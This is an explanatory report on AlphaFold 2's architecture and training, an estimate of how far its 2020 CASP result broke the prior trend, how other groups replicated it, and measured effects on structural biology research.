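The first step is still an ordinary database search. Standard programs look for relatives of the target sequence in several collections. The largest, the Big Fantastic Database, covers 2.2 billion sequences, including many from DNA in soil and seawater. DeepMind set the search to miss as few relatives as possible, even though this lets in some unrelated sequences.

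Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2's accuracy fell substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 related sequences, but improved little beyond about 100. They suspect that the model needs the alignment to find roughly the right shape, but not to work out the details.

The search also looks for templates. AlphaFold 2 can work without them, and they have little influence when the alignment is large. One CASP target, a transporter protein called LmrP, had an alignment of 5,702 sequences. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* that they changed the templates to try to get a different shape for LmrP. This had little effect until they cut the alignment to 30 sequences.

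### Two linked tables

The first and largest part of the network, the Evoformer, works on two tables. One is the alignment, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position. The other, the pair representation, has a cell for every pair of positions in the target protein and comes to describe how the two positions relate in space. Each cell in either table holds a list of numbers, which the Evoformer updates in 48 successive blocks.

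Many of the updates use attention, the mechanism behind large language models. The network updates each cell with information from other cells, using the numbers in the cells to calculate how much weight to give each one. In the alignment, attention runs along the rows, connecting positions within one sequence, and down the columns, connecting the same position in different species' sequences.

AlphaFold 2 passes information from the alignment to the pair table by multiplication. If every E in the invented alignment is replaced with −1 and every K with +1, the product of positions 2 and 7 is −1 in all six rows, so its average is −1. If the charges had changed independently, the products would mostly cancel out. AlphaFold 2 does something similar for every pair of columns, but with long lists of numbers that it has learned. It can therefore detect other joint changes, such as one side chain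 getting smaller when its neighbour gets larger.

The pair table also affects the alignment. If the table suggests that two positions are close, the network gives them more weight when it compares positions within each sequence. A weak correlation that would be easy to miss on its own can then count as evidence. The first AlphaFold reduced the alignment to summary statistics before its main network ran, so that network could not use what it inferred about the structure to reexamine the sequences.

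### Why triangles help

The distances between three points limit one another. If position i is 6 ångströms from position k, and k is 5 from j, then i and j must be between 1 and 11 ångströms apart:

|d(i,k) − d(k,j)| ≤ d(i,j) ≤ d(i,k) + d(k,j)

AlphaFold 2 updates the cell for i and j using the cells for i and k and for j and k, for every possible k. DeepMind designed two versions of the triangle update, one based on multiplication and one on attention. Either works well alone, but the network is more accurate with both. Both require a lot of computation, because a protein of 384 amino acids has about 57 million combinations of i, j and k.

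The design makes it easy for three related cells to share information, but the cells hold learned numbers rather than distances, and nothing in the updates forces the distances to obey the inequality. In a second post, *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), AlQuraishi explains that he and others had instead been trying to enforce the geometry mathematically. He considers DeepMind's approach a general lesson in how to use expert knowledge in a neural network.

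### Building the structure

The second part of the network, the structure module, converts the tables into a 3D shape. It receives the pair table and the top row of the alignment, which belongs to the target protein. It treats each amino acid's three backbone atoms as a rigid triangle with a position and an orientation. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way. According to *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine*, the module then moves and rotates them in eight rounds, using the same parameters each time.

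The triangles don't have to stay connected while they move. In a real chain, bending one joint swings everything beyond it, so correcting one part can move another out of place. Because the triangles move separately, the network can improve all their positions at once. The intermediate shapes are often physically impossible as a result, so they don't show how the protein folds.

A protein has the same shape whichever way it faces. DeepMind built this into the structure module with a type of attention that gives the same result however the whole protein is turned or moved. Small additional networks then predict the angles of the side chains. Finally, a conventional physics program repairs broken bonds and overlapping atoms, but this doesn't make the predicted structure more accurate by CASP's main score.

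### Measuring the error

To train the network, DeepMind needed a measure of how far a predicted structure is from the real one. Comparing distances between atoms isn't enough, because a mirror image has all the same distances, and the mirror image of a protein is a different molecule. AlphaFold 2's main measure is the frame-aligned point error, or FAPE. A frame is the position and orientation of one amino acid's backbone triangle. Apart from a scaling factor, the error is:

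FAPE = average over all k and i of min(c, ‖x(i,k) − x*(i,k)‖)

- x(i,k) is the predicted position of atom i relative to frame k.
- x*(i,k) is the same position in the experimental structure.
- c is a cap, so that one very large error can't dominate the average.

The measure lines up the predicted and true structures on one amino acid, checks how far every atom is from its true place, and repeats this for every other amino acid. If a protein has two equal halves, each predicted perfectly but joined at the wrong angle, then half of the checks compare an amino acid with an atom in the same half and find no error. The measure therefore reflects that each half is correct, whereas a single overall comparison might make the entire structure look wrong.

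DeepMind added several other training goals. In one, the network must fill in letters hidden in the alignment. In the invented example, if the E at position 7 were hidden for species C, the K at position 2 would be a strong clue. The network can learn from this which positions change together, without a hand-written formula for correlation.

### Recycling and confidence

After producing a structure, AlphaFold 2 feeds it back into the network along with the two tables and runs again, up to three more times, a process DeepMind calls recycling. Each pass goes through 48 blocks, so the network can revise its prediction up to 192 times.

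Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to show the network's predicted structure after each block. For LmrP, the network found the right structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging the structure almost until the last block. DeepMind's first search for ORF8 had produced an alignment of only 19 sequences.

AlphaFold 2 also estimates its own accuracy for each amino acid, on a scale from 0 to 100 called pLDDT. The underlying score, lDDT, is the percentage of distances to nearby atoms that the model gets right, averaged over tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. The network learned to estimate this score by training on the actual scores of its predictions. An estimate above 70 usually means the backbone is correct, and one above 90 usually means most side chains are too.

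These estimates are useful but imperfect, with a correlation of 0.76 between estimated and actual accuracy on 10,795 recent protein chains. A low estimate can also reflect a part of the protein that has no fixed shape, rather than a failed prediction. At CASP, DeepMind ran five versions of the network on each protein and usually ranked the results by this estimate.

### Knowledge built into the design

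DeepMind used knowledge from biology, geometry and physics throughout the system:

| Part | Knowledge | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Database search and templates | Related proteins usually have similar shapes | Evolution |
| Links between the two tables | Positions in contact tend to change together | Evolution |
| Triangle updates | Distances between three points limit one another | Geometry |
| Structure module | Turning a protein doesn't change its shape | Geometry |
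| FAPE | A mirror image is a different structure | Geometry |
| Final repair | Bonds have set lengths and atoms can't overlap | Physics |

The network learned the rest from examples. For instance, it forms hydrogen bonds correctly, although DeepMind gave it no rule or score for them. It also arranged the side chains accurately around the zinc-binding site of one CASP protein, although it has no representation of zinc.

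One reason to build so much knowledge into the network was the shortage of data. Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a post written soon after the 2020 results, notes that about 170,000 known structures make a small dataset for a neural network. A network that has to learn basic geometry from data needs more examples than one whose design already accounts for it.

### Training

The known structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where laboratories deposit their results. DeepMind used only those released by 30 April 2018. Many entries are near-copies of one another, so the training procedure grouped similar proteins and picked members of large groups less often.

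DeepMind trained the network on random pieces of proteins, each 256 amino acids long, because whole proteins needed too much memory. The network processed 128 pieces at a time and about 10 million in total. This took around a week on 128 cores of Google's third-generation TPU chips. DeepMind then spent about four more days training it on pieces 384 amino acids long.

One CASP target had 2,180 amino acids, far more than anything the network had trained on, and parts of the predicted structure were wrongly folded or hardly folded at all. DeepMind's researchers first got around this by predicting sections separately and giving those predictions to the network as templates. Training on longer pieces of protein then made this manual work unnecessary.

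DeepMind also trained on sequences whose structures nobody had determined, using a method called self-distillation. It first trained a network and used it to predict structures for 355,993 sequences. It kept the high-confidence predictions and trained a new network from scratch, taking 75% of the examples from them and 25% from the Protein Data Bank. DeepMind gave the new network smaller alignments than the first, so it had to reach the same answers from less information. Self-distillation considerably improved the new network's accuracy.

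AlphaFold 2's eleven days of training on 128 cores used about 3.9 core-years. That figure excludes the first network, the extra versions entered in CASP and all the experiments that led to the final design. AlphaZero's Go training used about 178 TPU-years, based on the 13 days reported for the final version, though it ran on different chips.

Once trained, AlphaFold 2 takes about a minute on a single V100 GPU to predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids, not counting the database search. This timing is for running the system without an averaging step that DeepMind later found unnecessary.

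### No self-play and no search

AlphaGo Zero could create its own training data by playing as many games as DeepMind's computers had time for, because the rules of Go determine who won each one. Proteins have no equivalent rule that a computer can apply with little computation, so checking a predicted structure takes an experiment.

Self-distillation is the part of AlphaFold 2's training most like self-play, since a second network learns from structures that the first one predicted. But DeepMind had no independent way to check which predictions were correct. It could filter them only by the first network's own confidence, and it kept real structures in the training data.

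AlphaFold 2 also has no search like AlphaGo Zero's. Recycling revises one structure a fixed number of times instead of exploring and comparing many. DeepMind compares predictions only at the end, when it ranks the five finished ones.

AlphaFold 2 therefore depended on data that already existed. Lupas and colleagues credit decades of work by scientists and many billions of dollars of public money for the data. The sequence databases were also essential, and removing the two main sources of environmental DNA lowered the average CASP score by 6.1 points. (DeepMind's later AlphaFold 3 relies less on alignments, according to *From structure prediction to ligand–target recognition*.)

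The training data also determine which structure AlphaFold 2 predicts when a protein has more than one. The protein LmrP, for example, can open towards the inside or the outside of a cell. AlphaFold 2's top-ranked prediction showed it open towards the inside, but in the experiment a large molecule inside the protein held it open towards the outside. The sequence DeepMind received did not include that molecule, so the network could not account for it.

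## How large was AlphaFold 2's jump, and what caused it?

AlphaFold 2's result in 2020 was about five years ahead of the trend since 2012, when scores on difficult proteins started to rise. It was over twenty years ahead if the trend includes the flat decade before that. Other groups had much the same data, so most of DeepMind's lead came from its method and from having the people and computers to find that method first.

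### Scores on the hardest proteins

Progress is easiest to see in CASP's free modelling category, which consists of targets with no detectable relative of known structure.

*AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* reports that predictions for moderately difficult proteins improved slowly between the mid-1990s and 2016, while the difficult ones remained intractable. In a 2018 post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi found almost no progress in the best groups' average scores on free modelling targets in the ten years before 2012.

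Contact prediction ended this plateau. *Starting at Go* links the method's rise to the rapid growth of DNA sequencing. In 2014 it helped only a little, because most of the hard targets still had too few known relatives. The large gain came in 2016 and got little press coverage, though AlQuraishi estimates it was about as many points as AlphaFold added two years later. That same year, Jinbo Xu's group showed that a deep neural network could turn raw correlations into much better contact predictions, and other groups adopted the idea.

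In 2018 the whole field improved again. Yang Zhang's group, which came second, improved by about as much as the best group had in an average recent round. AlphaFold improved by about 1.8 times that amount. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) draws a trend line through the best predictions in each round, from the easiest targets to the hardest. The 2018 line stayed above a score of 60 even for the hardest targets, which usually means the overall fold is right.

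The 2020 line starts at about 95 and falls only to about 85. Three-quarters of the free modelling targets scored 80 or more, and about 30% scored above 90. Another group beat AlphaFold 2 on only four targets. Overall, Jumper and colleagues report a median score of 92.4 across 92 domains, which are sections of a protein that fold more or less independently, and 58 of them scored above 90.

CASP also ranks groups by z-score, which is a group's score on a target minus the average for all groups, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). CASP's *TS Analysis* explains that the organisers remove very poor models and recalculate the z-scores before adding them up. AlphaFold 2's total was 244.0, and the next group, led by David Baker at the University of Washington, had 90.8. The gap shows how thoroughly DeepMind won, but it can't be converted into years of progress,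 because a z-score depends on how widely the groups' scores vary. If every other group had scored between 60 and 62 on a target, a score of 70 would have earned a very high z-score.

AlphaFold 2's accuracy also held outside the competition. Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind tested it on 3,144 recently solved protein chains that had no close relative in its training data. They found a median backbone error of 1.46 ångströms, measured on whole chains rather than the separate domains that CASP scores.

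### How many years ahead of trend?

AlQuraishi's estimates and the CASP trend lines give a rough pace of progress. In 2018 the line for the hardest targets was at a little over 60. AlQuraishi wrote that if the steeper trend continued, the average score might reach about 85 in two more rounds, or four years. That implies 12.5 points per round, or 6.25 a year. CASP's website gives nearly the same pace for 2016 to 2018, when the average for the best free modelling predictions rose from 52.9 to 65.7. Dividing the 12.5 points by 1.8 gives the pace from 2012 to 2016, about 7 points per round or 3.5 a year.

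AlphaFold 2 raised the line for the hardest targets from about 60 to about 85, so against the trend before 2018:

discontinuity = (85 − 60) ÷ 3.5 − 2 ≈ 5 years

The relative size of the jump depends heavily on whether the past rate includes the plateau, because a gain of 14 points between 2002 and 2016 is only one point a year.

| Past rate | Points per year | AlphaFold 2 alone, from 2018 | Both AlphaFolds, from 2016 |
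|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2016 | 3.5 | 5 years | 7 years |
| 2002 to 2016 | 1 | 23 years | 34 years |
| AlQuraishi's steeper line | 6.25 | 2 years | not applicable |

The last column combines the two AlphaFolds into a single jump, which seems reasonable because the same company made both within four years. On its own, the first AlphaFold was less than two years ahead of the 2012 to 2016 trend.

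As with AlphaGo, the jump exceeds AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity at the slower rate but not at the faster one. The faster rate is probably the better guide to what a forecaster should have expected in 2018, because contact prediction had clearly started a new trend and sequence databases were still growing. But that rate is based on only two intervals, with nearly all the progress in the second, and AlQuraishi himself told readers to be very cautious about it. The jump is hard to call robust by AI Impacts' standards.

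AlQuraishi's extrapolation was off by only two years, or one CASP round. But he hadn't relied on it, and had warned that the trend would probably need new conceptual breakthroughs to continue. In 2018, he himself expected that most targets would not score above 90 until the late 2020s. When he heard two years later that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed that the median score would be around 80. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he writes that he had never expected to see such a rapid scientific advance.

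He had also predicted a typical backbone error of 4 ångströms by 2022. The second-best group in 2020 was roughly on course for that, so without DeepMind the 2020 round would have looked like ordinary good progress. AlphaFold 2's error was already down to 1.6 ångströms.

### A ceiling at 100 and a test every two years

A method starting from 60 can gain at most 40 points. At 3.5 points a year, that is a discontinuity of at most nine and a half years, so even perfect predictions in 2020 would have fallen short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The practical limit is lower because experimental structures contain errors, and earlier CASP trend lines had suggested a maximum of about 90.

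Some of AlphaFold 2's lost points may not reflect mistakes. The hardest targets tended to have the least precise experimental structures. One of its lowest scores was for a protein whose structure a laboratory had determined by nuclear magnetic resonance, and the best predictions fitted some of the laboratory's measurements better than the published structure did. Another low score was for one piece of a bacterial flagellum made of 52 interlocking parts, and the competitors did not know how the parts fitted together.

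Points near the top of the scale are also harder to gain than points lower down. By the CASP organisers' conversion, going from 80 to 90 means cutting the backbone error from about 2.5 ångströms to 1.5. One way to allow for this is to measure the percentage by which the gap to 100 shrinks each year. On the rough figures above, the gap fell from 66 points in 2012 to 52 in 2016, or about 6% a year. It then fell from 40 in 2018 to 15 in 2020, which would have taken about 17 years at the earlier rate. By this measure, AlphaFold 2 came about 15 years early instead of five.

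The interval between tests is another problem, because two years of steady improvement inside one company look like a single step when the only public measurements come at the beginning and the end. Academic groups contributed too. AlQuraishi complained in 2018 that they kept their discoveries secret until each CASP was over, so the field really exchanged ideas only once every two years. With measurements this far apart, a two-year discontinuity is hard to distinguish from chance in the timing of the rounds.

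The organisers also judged the 2020 targets harder than those of the previous few rounds, so the raw scores probably understate the improvement a little.

### What the method contributed

DeepMind measured how much AlphaFold 2's parts contributed by removing them in ablation tests, including the templates, the triangle updates, recycling, the prediction of hidden letters in the alignment, and the structure module's geometric attention. Jumper and colleagues conclude that many different mechanisms contribute to the accuracy. No single removal lowered accuracy to the level of the network's 2018 predecessor. Removing both the geometric attention and recycling caused the largest loss, though removing the geometric attention alone had only a small effect.

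This kind of overlap makes it hard to say how much each idea contributed. The clearest example is environmental DNA. Removing both of its main sources lowered the score by 6.1 points, but removing only the Big Fantastic Database lowered it by 0.4, and removing only MGnify lowered it by 0.7, because each database made up for most of the loss of the other.

Several of AlphaFold 2's ideas already existed. AlQuraishi and, separately, John Ingraham and colleagues had built end-to-end networks by 2018, but these used much less evolutionary information and couldn't compete. AlQuraishi's group had also spent two years on networks that work directly with atoms in space, but the computing requirements slowed them down. DeepMind invented some new components and also got a large number of good ideas working in one system.

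In 2008, CASP's organisers added a category for refining rough models because they thought statistical methods would eventually reach a limit and only simulating the forces between atoms could supply the fine detail. AlphaFold 2 disproved this assumption in 2020, when it directly reached an accuracy that no refinement method came near.

### Computing power

AlphaFold 2's final training run was large for a university but small for DeepMind. In a 2020 post, the Oxford Protein Informatics Group reported that the Baker and Zhang groups had each trained their programs on about four GPUs for a couple of weeks. DeepMind described its hardware, 128 TPU cores, as roughly equal to 100 to 200 GPUs, so it had about 25 to 50 times as much computing power as either group.

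The Oxford post estimates that renting enough hardware to repeat the run would have cost between $25,000 and $200,000. Many university departments could have afforded that, but not the experiments that came before it, which the post estimates brought the total to several million dollars. A test that took Baker's group a month might take DeepMind a few hours. The post also points out that some network designs need so much memory that nobody without the hardware would seriously consider them.

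AlphaFold 2 also took far less computation to train than AlphaGo Zero. It used 3.9 core-years, while AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run used roughly 180 TPU-years. The two ran on different chips, but that difference is much too small to reverse a gap of about 46 times.

DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that each prediction during the competition took between 5 and 40 GPUs and anywhere from hours to days, depending on the protein. AlQuraishi found this baffling, since nothing he knew of the design seemed to require so much computing power. Dropping the averaging step later made the network eight times faster, and a better compiler sped it up further.

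### Data

Better data explains part of the field's progress before 2020. AlQuraishi noticed that programs using evolutionary information did better in the 2018 round than in 2016, even if the programs themselves had not changed. He attributed this to the larger number of sequences available.

The data explains much less of DeepMind's lead. The Protein Data Bank and the standard search tools were open to everyone. DeepMind released the Big Fantastic Database publicly, and several other CASP teams used it in the same round.

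The number of known protein structures wasn't growing fast enough to produce a jump either. AlQuraishi pointed out in 2018 that the rate of new structures was not increasing, so waiting for more would not solve the problem.

OpenFold helps show how many structures AlphaFold 2's method needed. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, including AlQuraishi, rebuilt AlphaFold 2 and trained it from scratch on different sets of data. Trained on the full set, the network scored about 83 on the lDDT scale of accuracy. It scored 81 when trained on a random 10,000 protein chains, under 8% of the total, and 64 when trained on only 1,000. When the team removed nearly all examples of helices or of sheets from the training data, the network could still predict some of the missing kind.

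The Protein Data Bank passed 10,000 structures around 1999, but that does not mean somebody could have built AlphaFold 2 then. A random sample of today's archive is more varied than the 1999 archive was, and OpenFold's alignments still came from modern sequence databases. The experiment suggests that the method, the computers and the sequences were all scarcer than the structures.

A recent test with general-purpose models also shows how much the databases matter. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how well AI coding agents could predict structures within a fixed time. The agents did reasonably well when they could consult sequence and structure databases, and much worse when they couldn't.

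### Why a company did it first

Dozens of university groups were working on protein structure in 2018, and their researchers probably numbered in the low hundreds. DeepMind had about ten people on the problem and beat them all. AlQuraishi called this an indictment of academic science.

AlQuraishi's main explanation was that academic groups seldom shared what they knew. Xu had worked out how to predict distances instead of contacts but assembled his structures with a fairly simple program, while Zhang had an excellent assembly program but fed it only contacts. Between them they had most of what they needed to rival the first AlphaFold, and AlQuraishi thought the field might have combined the two by 2020. DeepMind's researchers could exchange such ideas whenever they liked. Universities also employed almost no professional software engineers for this kind of work, and he guessed that about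 half of AlphaFold's improvement that year came from careful engineering of the neural network.

After the 2020 result he put more weight on the people, and said that a different team inside DeepMind would probably have got a different outcome. He also thought organisation mattered more than money. DeepMind's staff were experienced, had little administrative work and stayed in the same job for years, whereas university groups depend on students and junior researchers who soon leave. DeepMind's staff also worked towards a single result. The summary DeepMind submitted to CASP listed 18 joint first authors, which would make little sense in a university, where careers depend on individual credit.

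The way DeepMind ran its entry fits this description. An automatic test checked the accuracy of the whole system every day during the competition. Researchers took weekly turns examining the predictions for signs of trouble, and the team treated each failure as a research problem as well as something to patch before the deadline. This led the team to train the network on longer pieces of protein partway through the round.

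AlQuraishi was a competitor, and his account is an informed opinion, because nobody can test how a university group with the same money would have done from 2018 to 2020. He also thought DeepMind's approach was limited to problems with a clear score and plenty of data, while in most of biology the hard part is deciding what to ask. He thought the work would have produced a wider range of ideas if it had taken ten years in many laboratories.

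### How quickly others caught up

Baker's group released RoseTTAFold in June 2021, less than seven months after the CASP results. DeepMind had not yet published its paper, and AlQuraishi had complained that DeepMind's conference talk contained almost no detail. The group knew only the general outline of AlphaFold 2, a network that passes information between the alignment, a table of amino acid pairs and a three-dimensional structure. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but well ahead of every other 2020 entry. Limited memory forced the group to train RoseTTAFold on pieces of protein totalling 260 amino acids, and the group thought hardware might explain some of the remaining gap.

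AlQuraishi distinguishes between scientific problems, where nobody knows whether a solution exists, and engineering problems, where competent people know what they have to build. In his view, AlphaFold 2 turned structure prediction from a scientific problem into an engineering one. The rapid development of RoseTTAFold supports this view, because the most important new information its developers had was that the approach worked.

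DeepMind published its method and released its code in July 2021. According to *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, it had planned to do so well before RoseTTAFold appeared. OpenFold matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy in 2022. It needed a substantial GPU cluster but no secret data, and the effort was much smaller than the volunteer project that rebuilt AlphaGo Zero.

Meta took a different route with ESMFold, also in 2022. Its researchers trained a language model with up to 15 billion parameters to fill in missing letters in protein sequences, and used that model in place of an alignment. This made predictions up to 60 times faster for short proteins. On the 2020 CASP targets, ESMFold scored 0.68 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with about 0.85 for AlphaFold 2. The gap was much smaller on an easier set of recent proteins, where ESMFold scored 0.83 and AlphaFold 2 scored 0.88. ESMFold's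 successor, ESMFold2, has since generated an open atlas that greatly increases the number of predicted structures, as Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*.

These replications show that AlphaFold 2's accuracy came from its method, which other groups could easily adopt. Once groups with less hardware learned how AlphaFold 2 worked, they closed most of the gap within months and the rest within about two years. They should have stayed far behind if DeepMind's lead had depended mainly on the size of its training run. Computing power and organisation look more important for finding the method than for using it.

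### CASP since 2020

Accuracy on single proteins levelled off almost immediately after AlphaFold 2. DeepMind did not enter CASP15, in 2022, but most of the leading groups built on AlphaFold 2. CASP's *groups analysis* gives the top-ranked entry an average GDT_TS of 83.9 over 108 domains, with the next three between 82.5 and 83.7. AlphaFold 2's first-choice predictions had averaged 88.0 in 2020. The targets were different, so the lower scores don't mean predictions had got worse, but there was no second jump. The leading groups' scores were also close together again, as they usually had been before DeepMind entered.

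Predictions of protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, improved much more. They had improved little in 2020, when AlphaFold 2 could predict only one chain at a time, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues expected the same methods to work on complexes soon. In 2022, the main score for how well predicted contacts between chains matched the experiment almost doubled.

At CASP16, in 2024, the assessors found that at least one group had predicted each domain's fold correctly, but they still described complexes as unsolved. Most groups used a version of AlphaFold as their core program and gained accuracy by improving the alignments, generating very many candidate structures and choosing among them. Antibodies attached to their targets were especially difficult. The group that did best on them got more than 60% right and did not rely mainly on AlphaFold.

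The organisers announced the CASP17 results in Rome in late 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins, complexes and antibodies. Its system, EnsembleFold, searches for additional evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best of their structures. Mao and Yang give the team's rankings but not its scores, so their account doesn't show how much accuracy has risen since 2024.

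## How much has AlphaFold changed biology and drug discovery?

AlphaFold 2 has become a standard tool in biology, and it has probably moved a good deal of basic research towards little-studied proteins. Its effect on medicine is much harder to find. By 2024 it had made no measurable difference to early drug research. In November 2026 Isomorphic Labs, the company Alphabet founded to design drugs with this kind of technology, was still preparing its first clinical trials.

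### How many people use it

In July 2021 DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, a European institute that runs biological databases, put about 365,000 predicted protein structures online for free. A year later they had covered about 200 million proteins, almost all those with a known sequence. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now contains more than 260 million structures. It has over 3.4 million users in 190 countries, according to *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*, an EMBL announcement from March 2026.

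Papers are a better guide to serious use, but the totals vary greatly with the counting method. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that more than 35,000 papers cite AlphaFold and more than 200,000 used elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, give a similar estimate of 218,000, but they include papers linked to AlphaFold only through a chain of citations, such as those that build on another paper that used it. They find that only about 28,000 papers cite AlphaFold directly for its method.

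*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that about 2% of protein papers published in 2024 cited one of the three main AlphaFold papers. Use is far more common in laboratories that determine structures by experiment. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) linked a fifth of the experimental structures deposited in 2024 to papers citing AlphaFold 2. Both figures probably understate use, because people who look something up in a database often don't cite the database. In *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper* (2023), Sosnick wrote that he heard the phrase "I alphafolded it" almost every day.

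### Making experiments easier

So far AlphaFold has mostly helped researchers do experiments rather than replacing the experiments. The clearest case is X-ray crystallography, which produced nearly three-quarters of the experimental structures in Hill and Stein's data. Researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and record how strongly they scatter in each direction. The detector can't record the phases, which describe how the scattered waves line up, and nobody can calculate the structure without them. The usual solution is molecular replacement, in which researchers calculate the phases that a similar protein structure would produce and use those as a first guess. Before 2021, this only worked if somebody had already solved the structure of a similar protein.

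For almost ten years, Lupas and colleagues had failed to interpret their X-ray data for a cell-membrane receptor. During the 2020 CASP round, a fellow assessor remarked that the leading group had either nearly solved the folding problem or cheated. The receptor was a good test because there was no published structure to copy. With AlphaFold 2's models, Lupas's group solved the structure easily. Models from other teams had roughly the right shape but too many local errors to be much use.

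Other laboratories soon did the same. Before AlphaFold 2's release, researchers used molecular replacement for just under half of the X-ray structures that had no detectable relative in the archive. Hill and Stein found that this share rose by 21 percentage points after the release. By early 2024, when researchers used this method on a protein without a close solved relative and reported their starting model, that model was an AlphaFold prediction in over half of cases.

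Predictions also help with electron microscopy, whose maps of large complexes are often too blurry to show individual atoms. Researchers can fit the predicted shapes of the separate proteins into the map. Sosnick's example is the nuclear pore complex, an assembly of hundreds of protein molecules that controls what enters and leaves a cell's nucleus.

In other cases, researchers have used a prediction to decide what to test. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure for Tmem81, which had no known role in reproduction, led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins formed a complex that binds Bouncer. Further experiments supported the idea, and the team published it in 2024.

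### Did scientists produce more?

AlphaFold's overall effect is hard to measure because good laboratories tend to adopt new tools first. Hill and Stein cite research by Yu, who found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold 2. A simple comparison of users and non-users would therefore overstate AlphaFold's effect, because its users were already more productive.

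Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, at the Innovation Growth Lab, compared researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with others whose careers had looked similar beforehand. They also checked the results against researchers who had adopted other important new methods in structural biology. AlphaFold 2's users submitted experimental structures at a 45% to 49% higher rate, more than the adopters of other methods did, but published only 2.5% more papers.

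The applied results were mixed. Papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles, but the researchers and laboratories using it saw no such increase. Matching can't remove differences that don't appear in the records, such as a new grant or a decision to start a large project. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they cannot separate AlphaFold 2's effect on productivity from any tendency of productive people to choose it.

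Hill and Stein found that the total number of experimental structures hardly changed after AlphaFold 2's release. This could still be consistent with a 45% increase among users. If users produced a fifth of all structures, a 45% boost to their output would have raised the total by only about 7%, which is easy to miss.

To avoid the adoption problem, Hill and Stein compared proteins instead of laboratories. About 8% of the 546,646 proteins in their sample already had an experimental structure when the predictions came out, so AlphaFold 2 added little for those but gave the rest their first structure. Hill and Stein counted papers about each protein, excluding those that reported structures. Research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the solved ones, and by 35% to 40% by 2024.

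This design has its own weakness, since the solved proteins were already much more popular, with at least nine times as many papers each. Hill and Stein have to assume that research on the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same percentage rate. It had done so in the years before 2021, which supports the assumption. They also compared short proteins on either side of 15 amino acids, the minimum length for which DeepMind made predictions. That test also showed an increase, but the sample was so small that by 2024 the effect could have been anywhere from twofold to two-hundredfold. The main result is also relative, so it could reflect researchers switching between proteins without doing more research in total.

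### Did it push research into new territory?

AlphaFold 2 predicts some proteins much better than others. In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) used this variation to study its effect on experimental work. They measured the share of each protein that it predicts with high confidence and compared changes in experiments before and after the release. For a protein predicted entirely with high confidence, experimental structures rose by 41%, and follow-up structures of proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. First structures of new proteins didn't increase, and those that appeared were more similar to proteins already solved. Mohnen and Gans worry that this will leave later AI systems with less varied training data.

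Sun and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Until 2021, the share of new structures that came from unfamiliar protein families was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points above the old trend. The change was concentrated in proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts well and in papers that cite it.

Mohnen and Gans have the stronger design for this question. Sun and colleagues compare the field with a projection from its past, so anything else that changed after 2021 could have contributed to the difference. Their comparison of citing and non-citing papers doesn't rule this out, because a team working on an unfamiliar protein has more reason to use AlphaFold. But the proteins AlphaFold 2 predicts well differ in many ways from those it predicts badly, and Mohnen and Gans can adjust only for the differences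 they measured.

There is more agreement about biologists who use structures but don't determine them. Sun and colleagues found that these biologists also turned towards genes without an experimental structure. By 2025, the share of their papers mentioning such genes was about a fifth higher than before AlphaFold 2, after adjusting for the earlier trend.

### What the predictions leave out

An AlphaFold database entry normally shows one shape, but many proteins work by changing shape. This limitation comes partly from the training data. ISTA, an Austrian research institute, points out that crystallography has encouraged the view that molecular structures are static. Its researchers have developed a way to guide AlphaFold with experimental measurements. Experimenters can also choose the conditions they want to study, for example by solving a protein's structure while it is attached to a particular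 drug.

Parts of many proteins have no fixed shape, particularly in animals and plants. AlphaFold 2 still assigns positions to the atoms in these regions, but usually with a low confidence score. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (2025) sorts low-scoring predictions into three groups. Some are nearly correct. Others look like badly formed helices and can mislead people. The rest are wide loops that the paper calls "barbed wire", which contain no useful information about shape.

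AlphaFold 2 is also poor at showing what a mutation does to a structure. Buel and Walters (2022), in *Can AlphaFold2 predict the impact of missense mutations on structure?*, tested mutations known to disrupt folding, and AlphaFold 2 predicted much the same fold as it did without them. This is unsurprising, because changing one letter of the target sequence leaves the rest of the alignment intact, and the alignment still indicates the normal shape.

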